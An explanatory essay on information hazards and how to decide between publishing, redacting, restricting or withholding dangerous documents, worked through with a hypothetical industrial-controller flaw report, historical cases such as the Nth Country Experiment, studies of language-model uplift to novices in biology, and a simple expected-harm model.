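# Dangerous documents: withholding, redacting or publishing them

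## What makes a document dangerous, and the ways to release or hold it

Some documents contain true information that could help a reader do serious harm. Whoever holds one must decide whether to publish it, publish it with parts removed, show it to a few people or withhold it. Physicists faced that decision after the first atomic bombs, and biologists face it when an experiment makes a pathogen more dangerous. The decision is routine in computer security, because a description of a software flaw helps both the people who will repair it and the people who would use it to break in. The same concern limits what AI companies report. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withheld details of the flaws its Mythos Preview model had found, over 99% of which had no patch at the time.

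Suppose a security researcher has written a 30-page report on a flaw in a common industrial controller, a small computer that runs pumps and valves in waterworks and factories. Twenty-four pages give context and defensive advice: which models have the flaw, what an intrusion looks like in the logs, and which network connections a plant should close until the manufacturer ships a repair. The other six give a working method for taking control of the device, command by command. A plant engineer can do her job with only the 24 pages. The manufacturer also wants the six, because it is hard to repair the flaw or test the repair without being able to trigger the flaw. Someone who means to stop a town's water supply would mainly want the six, but the 24 would also help him somewhat.

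### Data, ideas and attention

The danger in such a document is usually called an *information hazard*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

The definition excludes false information, however harmful. If the six pages described a method that did not work, they would not be an information hazard. True information can be a hazard before it causes any harm. A report lying in a drawer counts because someone might copy it. A paper on a plausibly dangerous technology also counts, even if the technology later turns out to be safe, as the research group Convergence Analysis pointed out in a guide to the concept. The group prefers the label "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to expect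 harm, and says it is probably unhelpful to call all biological research an information hazard.

Bostrom also defined information hazards relative to a particular party. Police who learn where a criminal is hiding will harm him, and rightly, so the information is hazardous only to him. A manufacturer embarrassed by the controller report could call it hazardous in the same sense, so when somebody calls a document hazardous, it makes sense to ask whose harm they mean.

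He then sorted hazards by the form the information takes, and three of these forms apply directly to documents. A *data hazard* lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The six pages of commands are a data hazard.

An *idea hazard* is the danger posed by a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. Sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed at it. In the controller report, the idea might fit in one sentence, such as "the device installs new software without checking who sent it." An experienced team could probably rebuild the method from that sentence but a novice could not, so how dangerous the idea is by itself depends on who reads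 it.

An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to a dangerous possibility, even one that is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must find out which are worth his effort, so anyone who singles out the potent ones does part of that work for him. Suppose a speaker had described the controller's weakness at an obscure conference years ago. The new report would add no new facts about the idea, but its title alone would pick this device out of thousands.

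*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical cases. When the Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that they thought such weapons useful, and it developed and used its own in the Second World War. American worry about bioterrorism likewise prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. The paper covers each case in half a sentence, taking the first from a history of weapons programmes and the second from a magazine profile. The cases illustrate how drawing attention to a weapon can lead others to pursue it, but not how often this happens.

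Some authors already write with attention hazards in mind. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2018) deliberately left the citations out of a paragraph on hazards that were already public. He argued that each link may seem nearly harmless, but that the links add up until dangerous technical details are within easy reach of everyone. The drawback is that readers cannot check the paragraph.

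Bostrom's catalogue of harms doesn't settle what to do with the controller report. He left open how common or serious the harms are and how they weigh against the benefits of information. In his closing discussion he remarks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to proceed as though it did not exist. He sketches two general attitudes, which are to choose more carefully which areas of knowledge to promote, or to stay loyal to free inquiry and accept the harms, and he declines to pick between them. Calling a document an information hazard therefore identifies a possible harm, which somebody still has to weigh against the document's benefits.

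### Two meanings of "infohazard"

The short form of the term, "infohazard", has two meanings, which causes confusion. Some people use it for information that harms whoever knows it, such as a spoiler or, in fiction, a joke so funny that its hearers die. Others use it for information that harms other people once it spreads, like the six pages. LessWrong's *Information Hazards*, a definition page on a discussion site where the word is common, includes both meanings, listing a formula for easy cold fusion in a garage alongside an idea that causes great mental harm.

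Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to using one word for both kinds of case. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022), he wanted to keep "infohazard" for cases where a person would say "Don't tell me that". He contrasted these with the DNA sequence of smallpox, which he would rather nobody knew, though he did not expect reading it to damage his own thinking. Similarly, the average person might even gain by being the one who knows a cheap recipe for making nuclear weapons from household materials, but society as a whole would much prefer that nobody knew it. He worried that "infohazard" had picked up strange and mystical overtones from the first kind of case, and that people carried them over to the second, which is mostly ordinary secret-keeping. For the second kind, he tried "sociohazard" and then settled on "exfohazard".

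One commenter under his post replied that people who work in biodefence do use the broad sense, that she had rarely met the narrow one, and that it seemed fair to let Bostrom's definition stand. Convergence Analysis goes further and calls the narrow use a misuse. They are right about the history, since Bostrom's own catalogue lists spoilers along with military secrets. But Yudkowsky's complaint still has force, because information that harms its knower needs different handling from information that helps someone harm others. In *Can knowledge hurt you?*, the script of an educational video, Liu and Writer list the remedies for the first kind as content warnings, spoiler-free zones and settings that let people opt out. These work because the reader wants to avoid the information. The attacker who wants the controller report does not, and a warning on its cover would only help him find it. From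 here on, we use Bostrom's broader term, but only for information that helps someone harm others.

### Six options for the controller report

Security researchers have had lists of disclosure options for decades. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, guidance from a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, gives four: full disclosure, limited disclosure, private disclosure to a vendor's customers, and no disclosure. For AI safety research, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes an ordered list of four: public release, release with redactions, controlled access, and delayed release, where the researchers disclose the material's existence and their reasons at once and publish the material later. Neither list includes cutting a text without saying so, and Navaie's also leaves out saying nothing about the material at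 all, because he wants a public log entry for every restriction. People do both, so a full list adds them to Navaie's four options, making six.

The table orders the options by how much the public learns, and attackers can read whatever the public can. "Defenders" are the manufacturer, the plants and the people who secure them.

| Option | The public knows | Defenders know | Attackers know |
|---|---|---|---|
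| Full publication | All 30 pages | All 30 pages | All 30 pages |
| Marked redaction | 24 pages, and that something is missing | The same, and what to ask for | The same, and where the gap is |
| Unmarked edit | 24 pages that look complete | The same, with no reason to ask for more | The same, unless they find another version |
| Restricted sharing | Little or nothing | All 30 pages if approved, otherwise little or nothing | Little or nothing, unless an approved reader leaks |
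| Withholding, existence admitted | That a report exists, perhaps on which product | The same, and whom to press for more | The same, perhaps with a product to examine |
| Withholding in silence | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless they find the flaw themselves |

**Full publication** in this field usually means releasing working attack code as well as a description. CERT/CC reports that its supporters believe customers need to see the full impact of a flaw to protect themselves, choose what to buy and demand action from the vendor, and that other researchers need the details to reproduce the finding. Some supporters publish without warning the vendor first. Everyone gets the same 30 pages on the same day, but an attacker could try the method that afternoon, while a waterworks may have to wait weeks before it can safely take a controller out of service.

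With a **marked redaction**, the researcher publishes the 24 pages and leaves a visible sign, such as a black bar or a note, in place of the other six. CERT/CC's limited disclosure is close to this. The finder withholds attack code and other technical details but gives users enough to protect themselves, in order to slow attackers down until the flaw is repaired. Delay suits a flaw that somebody will eventually fix, but it is less obviously suited to a pathogen, which no manufacturer will patch. The sign may also attract attention, because, as Bostrom warned, an adversary who notices concealment may infer that the hidden thing is valuable.

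An **unmarked edit** removes the six pages, renumbers the rest and smooths the joins so that readers see no sign of a cut. It stays hidden only as long as no reader can compare two versions. The *Smyth report*, the official American account of the atomic bomb project, had two public editions in 1945, and the second left out a few sentences about fission products that had nearly kept the Hanford reactors from running. According to Liu and Writer, Soviet researchers noticed the deletion and learned from it that the effect mattered. An unmarked edit can also mislead the people it is supposed to protect. An engineer who takes the 24 pages for the whole document may conclude that nobody has a working attack yet and put off the repair.

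**Restricted sharing** has no single place in the table's order. It ranks below redaction for the public but above it for the defenders who matter most, because the manufacturer gets the six pages. Project Zero, Google's team of flaw-finders, starts this way. It sends the vendor a detailed technical description, which becomes public after 90 days, or 30 days after a fix if the fix comes sooner (Google Project Zero, 2019). It can be difficult to reach everyone who needs to know. CERT/CC considers private notice workable where the vendor can contact all its customers, but often impractical for widely deployed software. A controller sold through distributors for fifteen years would be a hard case. Each additional approved reader is also another person who might leak the document.

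The fifth option is **withholding the document but admitting that it exists**. Project Zero has done this since July 2025, in addition to its restricted sharing. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of sending a report, the team would publish the vendor's name, the product and the relevant dates, but no technical details. The notice is for companies that use the vendor's product in their own, such as those that build a chipmaker's driver into a device. These companies often fail to pick up a fix that already exists, and a public notice gives them something to follow up on. Willis argued that it would not help attackers, because until the deadline the team releases no attack code or anything else it believes would materially help someone find the flaw.

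That seems right for a single entry but is less convincing for the list as a whole. On November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page had 44 open entries still within their deadlines, and 25 of them named Apple's image codecs, the code that decodes picture files. An attacker who reads the page doesn't learn how any of those flaws work, but may well conclude that the codecs are a good place to look for flaws. This is an attention hazard, probably a small one, and Google accepts it to get faster repairs.

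An admission can reveal even less. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws in which a new entry consists of a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the text of the finding. Outsiders see only these until Anthropic notifies the people who maintain the software. Nobody can practically work out the text from the hash, but once the text is published, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. They have to trust the date, since it comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. The person who found the flaw in the controller could also publish a hash, which would let her prove later what she had known without naming the device now.

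**Withholding in silence** leaves no trace. Vendors sometimes prefer it to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, and some finders choose it in the hope that nobody else will find the flaw. It is hard to say whether that hope is usually justified, because CERT/CC notes that data on the results are scarce, since the cases are hidden by definition.

A holder can also move between these options over time. Project Zero normally gives the vendor everything on the first day, publishes a one-line notice within a week and, if all goes to plan, publishes in full a few months later. A step that deals with one hazard can leave others in place. Cutting the six pages deals with the data hazard, but leaves the idea hazard in the remaining 24 and the attention hazard in the title. The idea hazard is hard to cut because it is part of the defensive advice: an instruction to block software updates from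 outside the plant shows any attentive reader where the weakness is. Lewis and colleagues describe the same split in biology, where in 2013 researchers announced what they took to be a new botulinum toxin while keeping its genetic sequence out of the public databases. Would-be makers did not get the sequence, but they could still read that such a toxin existed and that, on the researchers' evidence, the existing antitoxins failed against it.

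Redaction works better when the idea is common knowledge and the details are scarce. Everyone knows that smallpox kills, so the sequence is most of what a document could add, and redacting it would have removed most of the danger had it not already been in the public domain when Bostrom wrote. If the danger lies in the idea, the holder has to use a stricter option further down the list. Restricted sharing limits the idea to approved readers, and withholding limits it to the holder, though the attention hazard remains if the holder's admission names the controller. Saying nothing, or publishing only a hash, keeps all three hazards from the public but also leaves the plant engineer without the 24 pages she could have used.

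## Finding which parts of the document would help an attacker

In the controller report, all the attack commands sit together on six pages. Few real documents are that tidy. The pages on how to spot an intrusion, for example, might reproduce a line from a log that contains the very command the intruder sent. So before choosing among the six options, the holder has to go through the text passage by passage and work out what each one would do for someone who wanted to cause harm. Five questions, taken in order, cover most of this:

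1. Who could use the passage: a novice, a skilled team, a government?
2. What do those people already know, and what could they find elsewhere?
3. What else would they need, in skill, materials and money?
4. How much of their work would the passage save?
5. Do defenders need the same passage?

The holder can judge what attackers already know only after deciding which attackers to consider. The answers to the second and third questions help answer the fourth, which is about *uplift*, or how much a document raises an attacker's chance of success. Saving attackers work counts as uplift because some people who would otherwise have given up or run out of money will now finish. If a passage gives no uplift to anyone, the holder can publish it without asking the fifth question.

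### The questions applied to the controller report

The six pages of commands are dangerous by almost every measure. Someone with no technical skill could type them in, and they aren't available elsewhere while the flaw is unpublished. An attacker would still need a way into the plant's network, which may be the hardest part for a novice. But the commands would spare a novice from having to find the flaw, which he probably couldn't do, and they might save an experienced team several weeks. The manufacturer needs these pages and the plant engineer does not, so they should go only to the manufacturer.

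The researcher should publish the advice to block software updates from outside the plant, because every plant needs it, and accept that it gives some small help to attackers. It would help only an experienced team of attackers, which might well have looked at the update mechanism early on anyway.

The log lines fall in between. An engineer needs the sequence of events and the error codes to recognise an intrusion, but may not need the full command, so the researcher can cut it and leave the rest. Suppose the report also lists the waterworks where the researcher found the device. The list has no technical content, but it would save an attacker the search for a target. Engineers don't need it, because they can check their own equipment against the model numbers.

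A document can help an attacker even if every fact in it is already public. Boyd (2011), in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, counts information as sensitive if it might be useful to terrorists and they would find it considerably harder, or impossible, to assemble by themselves. He discusses a 2005 study of how someone might poison the American milk supply. A health official asked the journal to hold it back, but the editors published it after a short delay. The president of the National Academy of Sciences defended them by saying that a simple Google search would turn up everything in the study that terrorists could use. Boyd calls this defence spurious, because thinking of the attack is part of the work and scattered facts that are harmless individually can become highly sensitive once somebody has put them together.

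Boyd makes the same point about the Smyth report on the atomic bomb project. American officials judged that it revealed nothing vital, but he cites the historian Michael Gordin, who thought the Soviets would have had to write their own guidebook without it.

Boyd also concedes that in the decade after the September 2001 attacks, journalists and officials described weak points in countless targets, and terrorists did not exploit them. He replies that a single spectacular attack could overturn that record, and that holders should judge the danger in advance instead of relying on recent experience. His reply is fair for rare disasters, but the record is still some evidence that most such descriptions give little help to the people who carry out attacks.

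### What three physicists worked out for themselves

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a nuclear weapons design laboratory in Livermore, California, began testing how much capable people can piece together on their own. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment, because American analysts worried about which country would get the bomb next and called it the "Nth country". The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American records, has reconstructed the project's history.

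None of the three physicists had worked on weapons. They could ask the laboratory's staff for a calculation or an experiment, but only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint. The staff answered only what they asked. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, compared this to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

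The physicists submitted a design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Nobody built it, but the laboratory tested it on paper the following April. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who coordinated the experiment, later told them that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) includes a more reserved critique by two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design. They concluded that the designers had no good grounds for their confidence in the yield they predicted.

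This bears on redaction because the details were missing from the start. The United States had kept its bomb designs secret for two decades, though everyone knew that a bomb was possible and could read much of the surrounding science. Three able people, working part of the time, figured out the missing details. Cutting such details from a document delays readers like them. Here the work took about three person-years, and a government could finish it sooner by hiring more physicists.

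The physicists named two advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb could be built, and they had a large literature published since 1945. The experiment can't show how much each contributed, because there was no second team that had the idea but only the science of 1940. It is therefore weaker evidence about idea hazards than it first seems. The physicists also said that coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem. If that is true in other fields, an attacker could still learn what to ask from a redacted document's headings and table of contents.

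Two details from the experiment make the "already public" defence look even weaker. The first is that the physicists recorded remarks overheard at the laboratory that might have given something away, and noted that none would have counted as a leak if it had come from someone they knew to be ignorant of weapons. Similarly, strangers on a forum may post thousands of guesses about the controller's update mechanism, and a researcher who has taken over the device confirms one of them by repeating it. The second detail is that when the Energy Department released the reports decades later, its reviewers blacked out the physicists' list of unclassified publications. Anyone could have read those publications, but only the physicists had picked out the useful ones from the rest of the library.

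The experiment does not show that a small country could have made a bomb, let alone a terrorist group. Under its rules, the designers had to assume that someone could make any material in any shape, and the production of nuclear material was left out. The National Security Archive calls access to that material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. The designers also had the help of the laboratory's computers. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the same, since these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. But they had picked the harder of two known approaches, partly because it appealed to them more, and they believed that the easier one would have taken much less time.

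### Skill that documents do not carry

Frank said in the laboratory's briefing that after the war many people mistakenly believed a few pieces of paper could carry the secret of the bomb to another country. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but most technical people would expect knowledge and understanding to be much harder to transfer. What documents leave out is usually called *tacit knowledge*, the skill people acquire through practice and by working alongside others who have it. The experiment does not refute Frank's view, because the tacit part of making a bomb may lie mostly in building it, which the rules excluded from the start.

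The record of terrorist groups also suggests that an attacker needs more than documents. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, equipment and legal protection as a religious body. But when it tried to use anthrax, it obtained only a harmless vaccine strain, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Materials mattered at least as much as skill in that failure, so the third question covers both.

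Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured what written help does for beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete a set of tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received no training beyond safety rules and a short course in using language models.

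The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they found, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all the tasks afterwards, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a drop of about a quarter and more than a doubling. The models date from mid-2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

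For someone holding a document, the internet-only group may be the more useful half of the trial. Its members could read any textbook or protocol on the open web and watch videos of people doing the work, but 71 of the 76 did not finish, including a dozen who left early or missed too many sessions. They also had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. This is decent evidence that few novices can complete a long procedure from published text alone, at least within eight weeks.

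But some steps were much easier than others. In the internet-only group, 55% succeeded at growing cells, although the researchers had expected this to be hard for people without a mentor. Bad information often caused the biggest problems for the novices with language models. One task required them to choose the right ingredients, and the models frequently named the wrong ones. In the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, described answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

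In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and concluded that both wrong advice and a lack of tacit knowledge had held novices back. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If the novices had failed only because they lacked practical skill, publishing an accurate protocol would not help them much. But if some failed because they lacked a few correct facts, publishing a passage that supplies those facts could give more uplift than the 1.4 estimate suggests.

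Language models helped novices far more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two studies set different tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't directly measure the value of hands-on skill, but a correct answer on a screen is easier to produce than a working experiment.

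Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the field relies too heavily on tacit knowledge as a safeguard, because the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. Their argument rests on expert judgment from about 60 years of combined laboratory work, not on measurement. The trial supports them on growing cells but not on finishing the whole sequence. The disagreement is largely about which attacker the document's holder has in mind, since the need for tacit knowledge is a real barrier for a novice on a deadline, but a trained biologist already has most of that knowledge.

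In computer security, the document can contain the skill an attacker would otherwise need. A novice can run a finished attack program without the understanding needed to write it. He might still not know which pump to stop or when, but the program does the difficult technical step for him. The third question therefore offers hardly any reassurance about working attack code, though it offers some about a laboratory protocol.

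### One memo as evidence for attention hazard

A passage that describes no method can still give an attacker a reason to start. The best-known evidence comes from two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan. The seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. One file was a message to Atif, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy. Al-Zawahiri admitted that al-Qaeda had taken notice of chemical and biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", through its frequent warnings that people could easily make them from common materials.

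The message is strong evidence in one respect, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to credit his enemies with the idea. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who in 1997 held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax could devastate Washington.

Other people have explained al-Qaeda's interest differently. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced it to the Tokyo subway attack. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* mentions frustration with a stalled nuclear programme as a possible motive. It is also unclear when the interest began. Nearly six weeks before al-Zawahiri wrote, *Bin-Ladin Men Reportedly Possess Biological Weapons* (Sharaf-al-Din, 1999) described confessions by defendants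 before an Egyptian military court that bin Laden's men had such weapons. This doesn't contradict al-Zawahiri, because confessions in such a court are poor evidence and he was looking back over an unstated period, but it makes the start harder to date.

One memo can establish that public worry drew the attention of at least one dangerous group, if its author understood his own motives, but not how often this happens or how many would-be attackers heard the same warnings and did nothing. Al-Qaeda also gained little capability from its interest. The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, the microbiologist it recruited could not obtain the pathogen, and the group had to abandon its laboratory in October 2001. Given these difficulties, the claim that had attracted al-Zawahiri, that the weapons were simple to make, looks exaggerated.

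He then read a book on the subject, used it to find further references, and asked Atif to have someone obtain them, which is perhaps more worrying for anyone who holds a document. Esvelt left out his citations to try to interrupt this sequence of warnings followed by technical reading.

The people who issued those warnings presumably wanted better defences, so the fifth question applies to warnings too. Defenders can sometimes be told before the public. Boyd reports that when ABC News investigated security at nuclear research reactors on 25 university campuses in 2005, it told the universities and government officials what it had found six weeks before the broadcast. Publishing a weakness does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, described gaps in the licensing of radioactive materials, and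 four years later its investigators exploited the same gaps. But withholding information by default also does harm. *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, an analysis of secrecy in counterterrorism, finds conditions under which sharing even information that could help terrorists strengthens defence, and attributes a harmful growth in government secrecy to the assumption that such sharing weakens it.

The title and opening paragraph of the controller report are the passages to check for this hazard. The model number has to appear somewhere public, because engineers will search for it. A line saying that any teenager could take over the device in ten minutes might hurry a reluctant plant manager, but it doesn't help an engineer work out what to close or repair, and al-Zawahiri said that this kind of claim had caught his attention.

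## Comparing the options by expected harm

Once the holder knows which passages would help an attacker, she can compare the options by the harm each would lead to on average. A simple model is enough to start with:

expected harm = chance of a successful attack × loss × (1 − defender benefit)

The *chance of a successful attack* covers a fixed period, say the next five years. It assumes that nobody has used the document to improve defences, because the defender benefit counts those improvements. The *loss* is the harm that one such attack would do, in whatever unit the holder prefers. The *defender benefit* is the share of the harm averted because people who can protect others have read the document. It is 0 if they learn nothing from it and would be 1 if they averted all the harm.

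### Working through the controller report

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a successful attack through the controller causes a loss of 1,000. The chance of such an attack is 1% if attackers don't have the report and 3% if they have all 30 pages.

If the researcher publishes everything, the chance of an attack is 3%. The manufacturer and the plants also read the whole report, and we assume this halves the harm. The expected harm is 0.03 × 1,000 × (1 − 0.5) = 15.

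A marked redaction leaves a visible gap that attracts some attackers, so the chance of an attack rises from 1% to 1.2% even if nobody recovers the six pages. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that somebody recovers them, and that recovery brings the chance back up to 3%. The overall chance of an attack is then 0.8 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.56%. Plants can follow the advice in the other 24 pages, but the manufacturer lacks the six it needs, so the defender benefit is only 0.3. The expected harm is 0.0156 × 1,000 × 0.7 = 10.9.

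If she withholds the report, there is still a 10% chance that it leaks, so the chance of an attack is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 3% = 1.2%. Defenders learn nothing, so the expected harm is 0.012 × 1,000 = 12.

With restricted sharing, more people hold the report and the leak probability is 0.2. The attack chance is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%. The manufacturer gets the six pages but many plant operators hear nothing, so suppose the defender benefit is again 0.3. The expected harm is 0.014 × 1,000 × 0.7 = 9.8.

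| Option | Attack chance | Defender benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 3% | 0.5 | 15 |
| Withholding | 1.2% | 0 | 12 |
| Marked redaction | 1.56% | 0.3 | 10.9 |
| Restricted sharing | 1.4% | 0.3 | 9.8 |

She could also combine two options by sending the manufacturer all 30 pages and publishing the 24 without the other six. Attackers then have two ways to get the six pages, and the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The chance of an attack is then 1.85%, higher than for either option alone. But if the manufacturer averts 30% of the harm and the plants avert 30% of what remains, 49% of the harm is left, and the expected harm falls to about 9.1.

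### What changes the ranking

In the table, redaction has a slightly lower expected harm than withholding. With a defender benefit of 0.3, the expected harm from redaction is 8.4 + 12.6 × the recovery probability. The expected harm from withholding is 12, so withholding is better when the recovery probability is above about 0.29.

The defender benefit matters as much. If the 24 pages avert only 10% of the harm, redaction gives 0.0156 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 14, which is worse than withholding and nearly as bad as full publication. The recovery probability at which redaction becomes worse than withholding also rises with the defender benefit, from 0.22 when the benefit is 0.25 to 0.36 when it is 0.35.

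The size of the loss does not affect the ranking, because it multiplies every row of the table by the same factor. Making every attack chance ten times smaller would not change the order either. The ranking depends on how many times likelier the document makes an attack, which is three times in this example. This is useful because the loss and the underlying chance of an attack are often the hardest inputs to estimate.

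Changing that ratio does change the order. If the whole report raised the attack chance from 1% to less than about 1.6%, full publication would be best. If it raised the chance above 8.5%, withholding would be best, because even a small risk of a leak would outweigh the help to the manufacturer. Between those two values, restricted sharing would be best.

The loss does matter when she compares security with everything else. Publication also helps science and lets the public see what researchers are doing, and the model leaves out these benefits. If the worst outcome is a pump that stops for an hour, the benefits could easily outweigh the differences in the table.

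### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

The example assumes an uplift and a defender benefit. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes what determines them. For attackers, the factors are whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it, both of which are covered by the questions about each passage.

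The attackers who gain most are therefore those capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". An intelligence agency that could find the controller's flaw in a week gains little from the report, as does someone who could not get into a plant's network.

Different parts of a document help attackers of different skill levels. Working code mostly helps less skilled attackers, because skilled ones could write it themselves from a description. An original insight mostly helps attackers who are skilled, but not quite skilled enough to have had it themselves. Cutting the six pages of commands therefore protects the waterworks mainly against less skilled attackers.

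The same questions apply to defenders: would they have known anyway, and can they use the knowledge? Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many people will work on a solution because of the publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

There is usually a reasonable case for publishing the details of a software flaw once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret prevents less harm.

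The case for publishing is much weaker for physical locks. In 2003 a researcher with a computer security background showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He said that no simple countermeasure was completely effective except giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The case is weaker still for nuclear engineering, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

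The industrial controller falls between ordinary software and locks. The manufacturer can write a patch, but many waterworks will get it late or not at all. A defender benefit of 0.5 from full publication may therefore be too high.

Shevlane and Dafoe also think researchers should disregard a common excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. If ten laboratories each expect one of the others to publish, all ten may publish something that would have stayed private if each had held back. This seems right for a field that can agree on a rule, but it is less convincing for a single holder who knows that a rival's paper comes out next week, because her silence would delay the information's release by only a few days.

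### Why rules for software flaws may not suit AI

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the trained weights, the numbers that make a model work, for the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared they would be used to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It then released them in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term borrowed from computer security.

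Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model to show that withholding it was futile. One of them objected to a delay of several months, pointing out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them.

Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison is misleading because misuse of AI often exploits how people deal with one another, which nobody can patch. They give the example of criminals who used generated speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's ability to recognise each other by voice, which is too useful for anyone to want to give up. Warning everyone to distrust what they hear may also make people distrust true information.

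Detection software is a possible answer, but attackers can train their systems to get past it. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat, and they found a version of this problem. After a detector had filtered out the articles it could recognise, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them. Using even a good detector for faked voices might require someone to monitor private calls.

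The main defenders may also learn little from publication, since companies such as Facebook employ many AI researchers of their own. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

They call their analysis preliminary, and "a significant fraction" is a judgement, since they don't count cases. Their main examples are fake text and fake voices, which exploit human trust. If an AI system finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can still patch it, so the older rules fit that case better. The argument is strongest where defence would require millions of people to change their habits.

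Publishing an attack also helps defenders less when few people are working on defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field rewards work on attacks more than work on defences. It accepts that this can be reasonable where researchers don't yet understand the threats, but argues that some areas have passed that stage. If the paper is right, attacks published in those areas may go unfixed for a long time.

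More defensive research would carry risk too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that building AI for defence can also speed up attacks, and lists as an open question how to tip the balance towards safety.

### What officials should tell the public about weak points

*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (2010), by the political scientists Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel, presents a formal model of a similar choice, in which a government decides when to release information that might help terrorists. The model includes attackers who choose where to strike and respond to what the government does, behavior that the simple formula leaves out.

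They distinguish two kinds of information. *General information* can help someone discover weak points that the government doesn't yet know about, such as data on how much current each power line carries. *Target-specific information* reveals a weak point that the government already knows about, such as where a factory stores dangerous chemicals.

For general information, Shapiro and Siegel model a race between the government and terrorists to find a limited number of weak points, which the government tries to fix and the terrorists try to attack. Releasing information speeds up both searches. Searching longer may lead the terrorists to a better target, but it uses up their resources and gives the government time to fix weak points. At some point the terrorists stop searching and attack the best target they have found.

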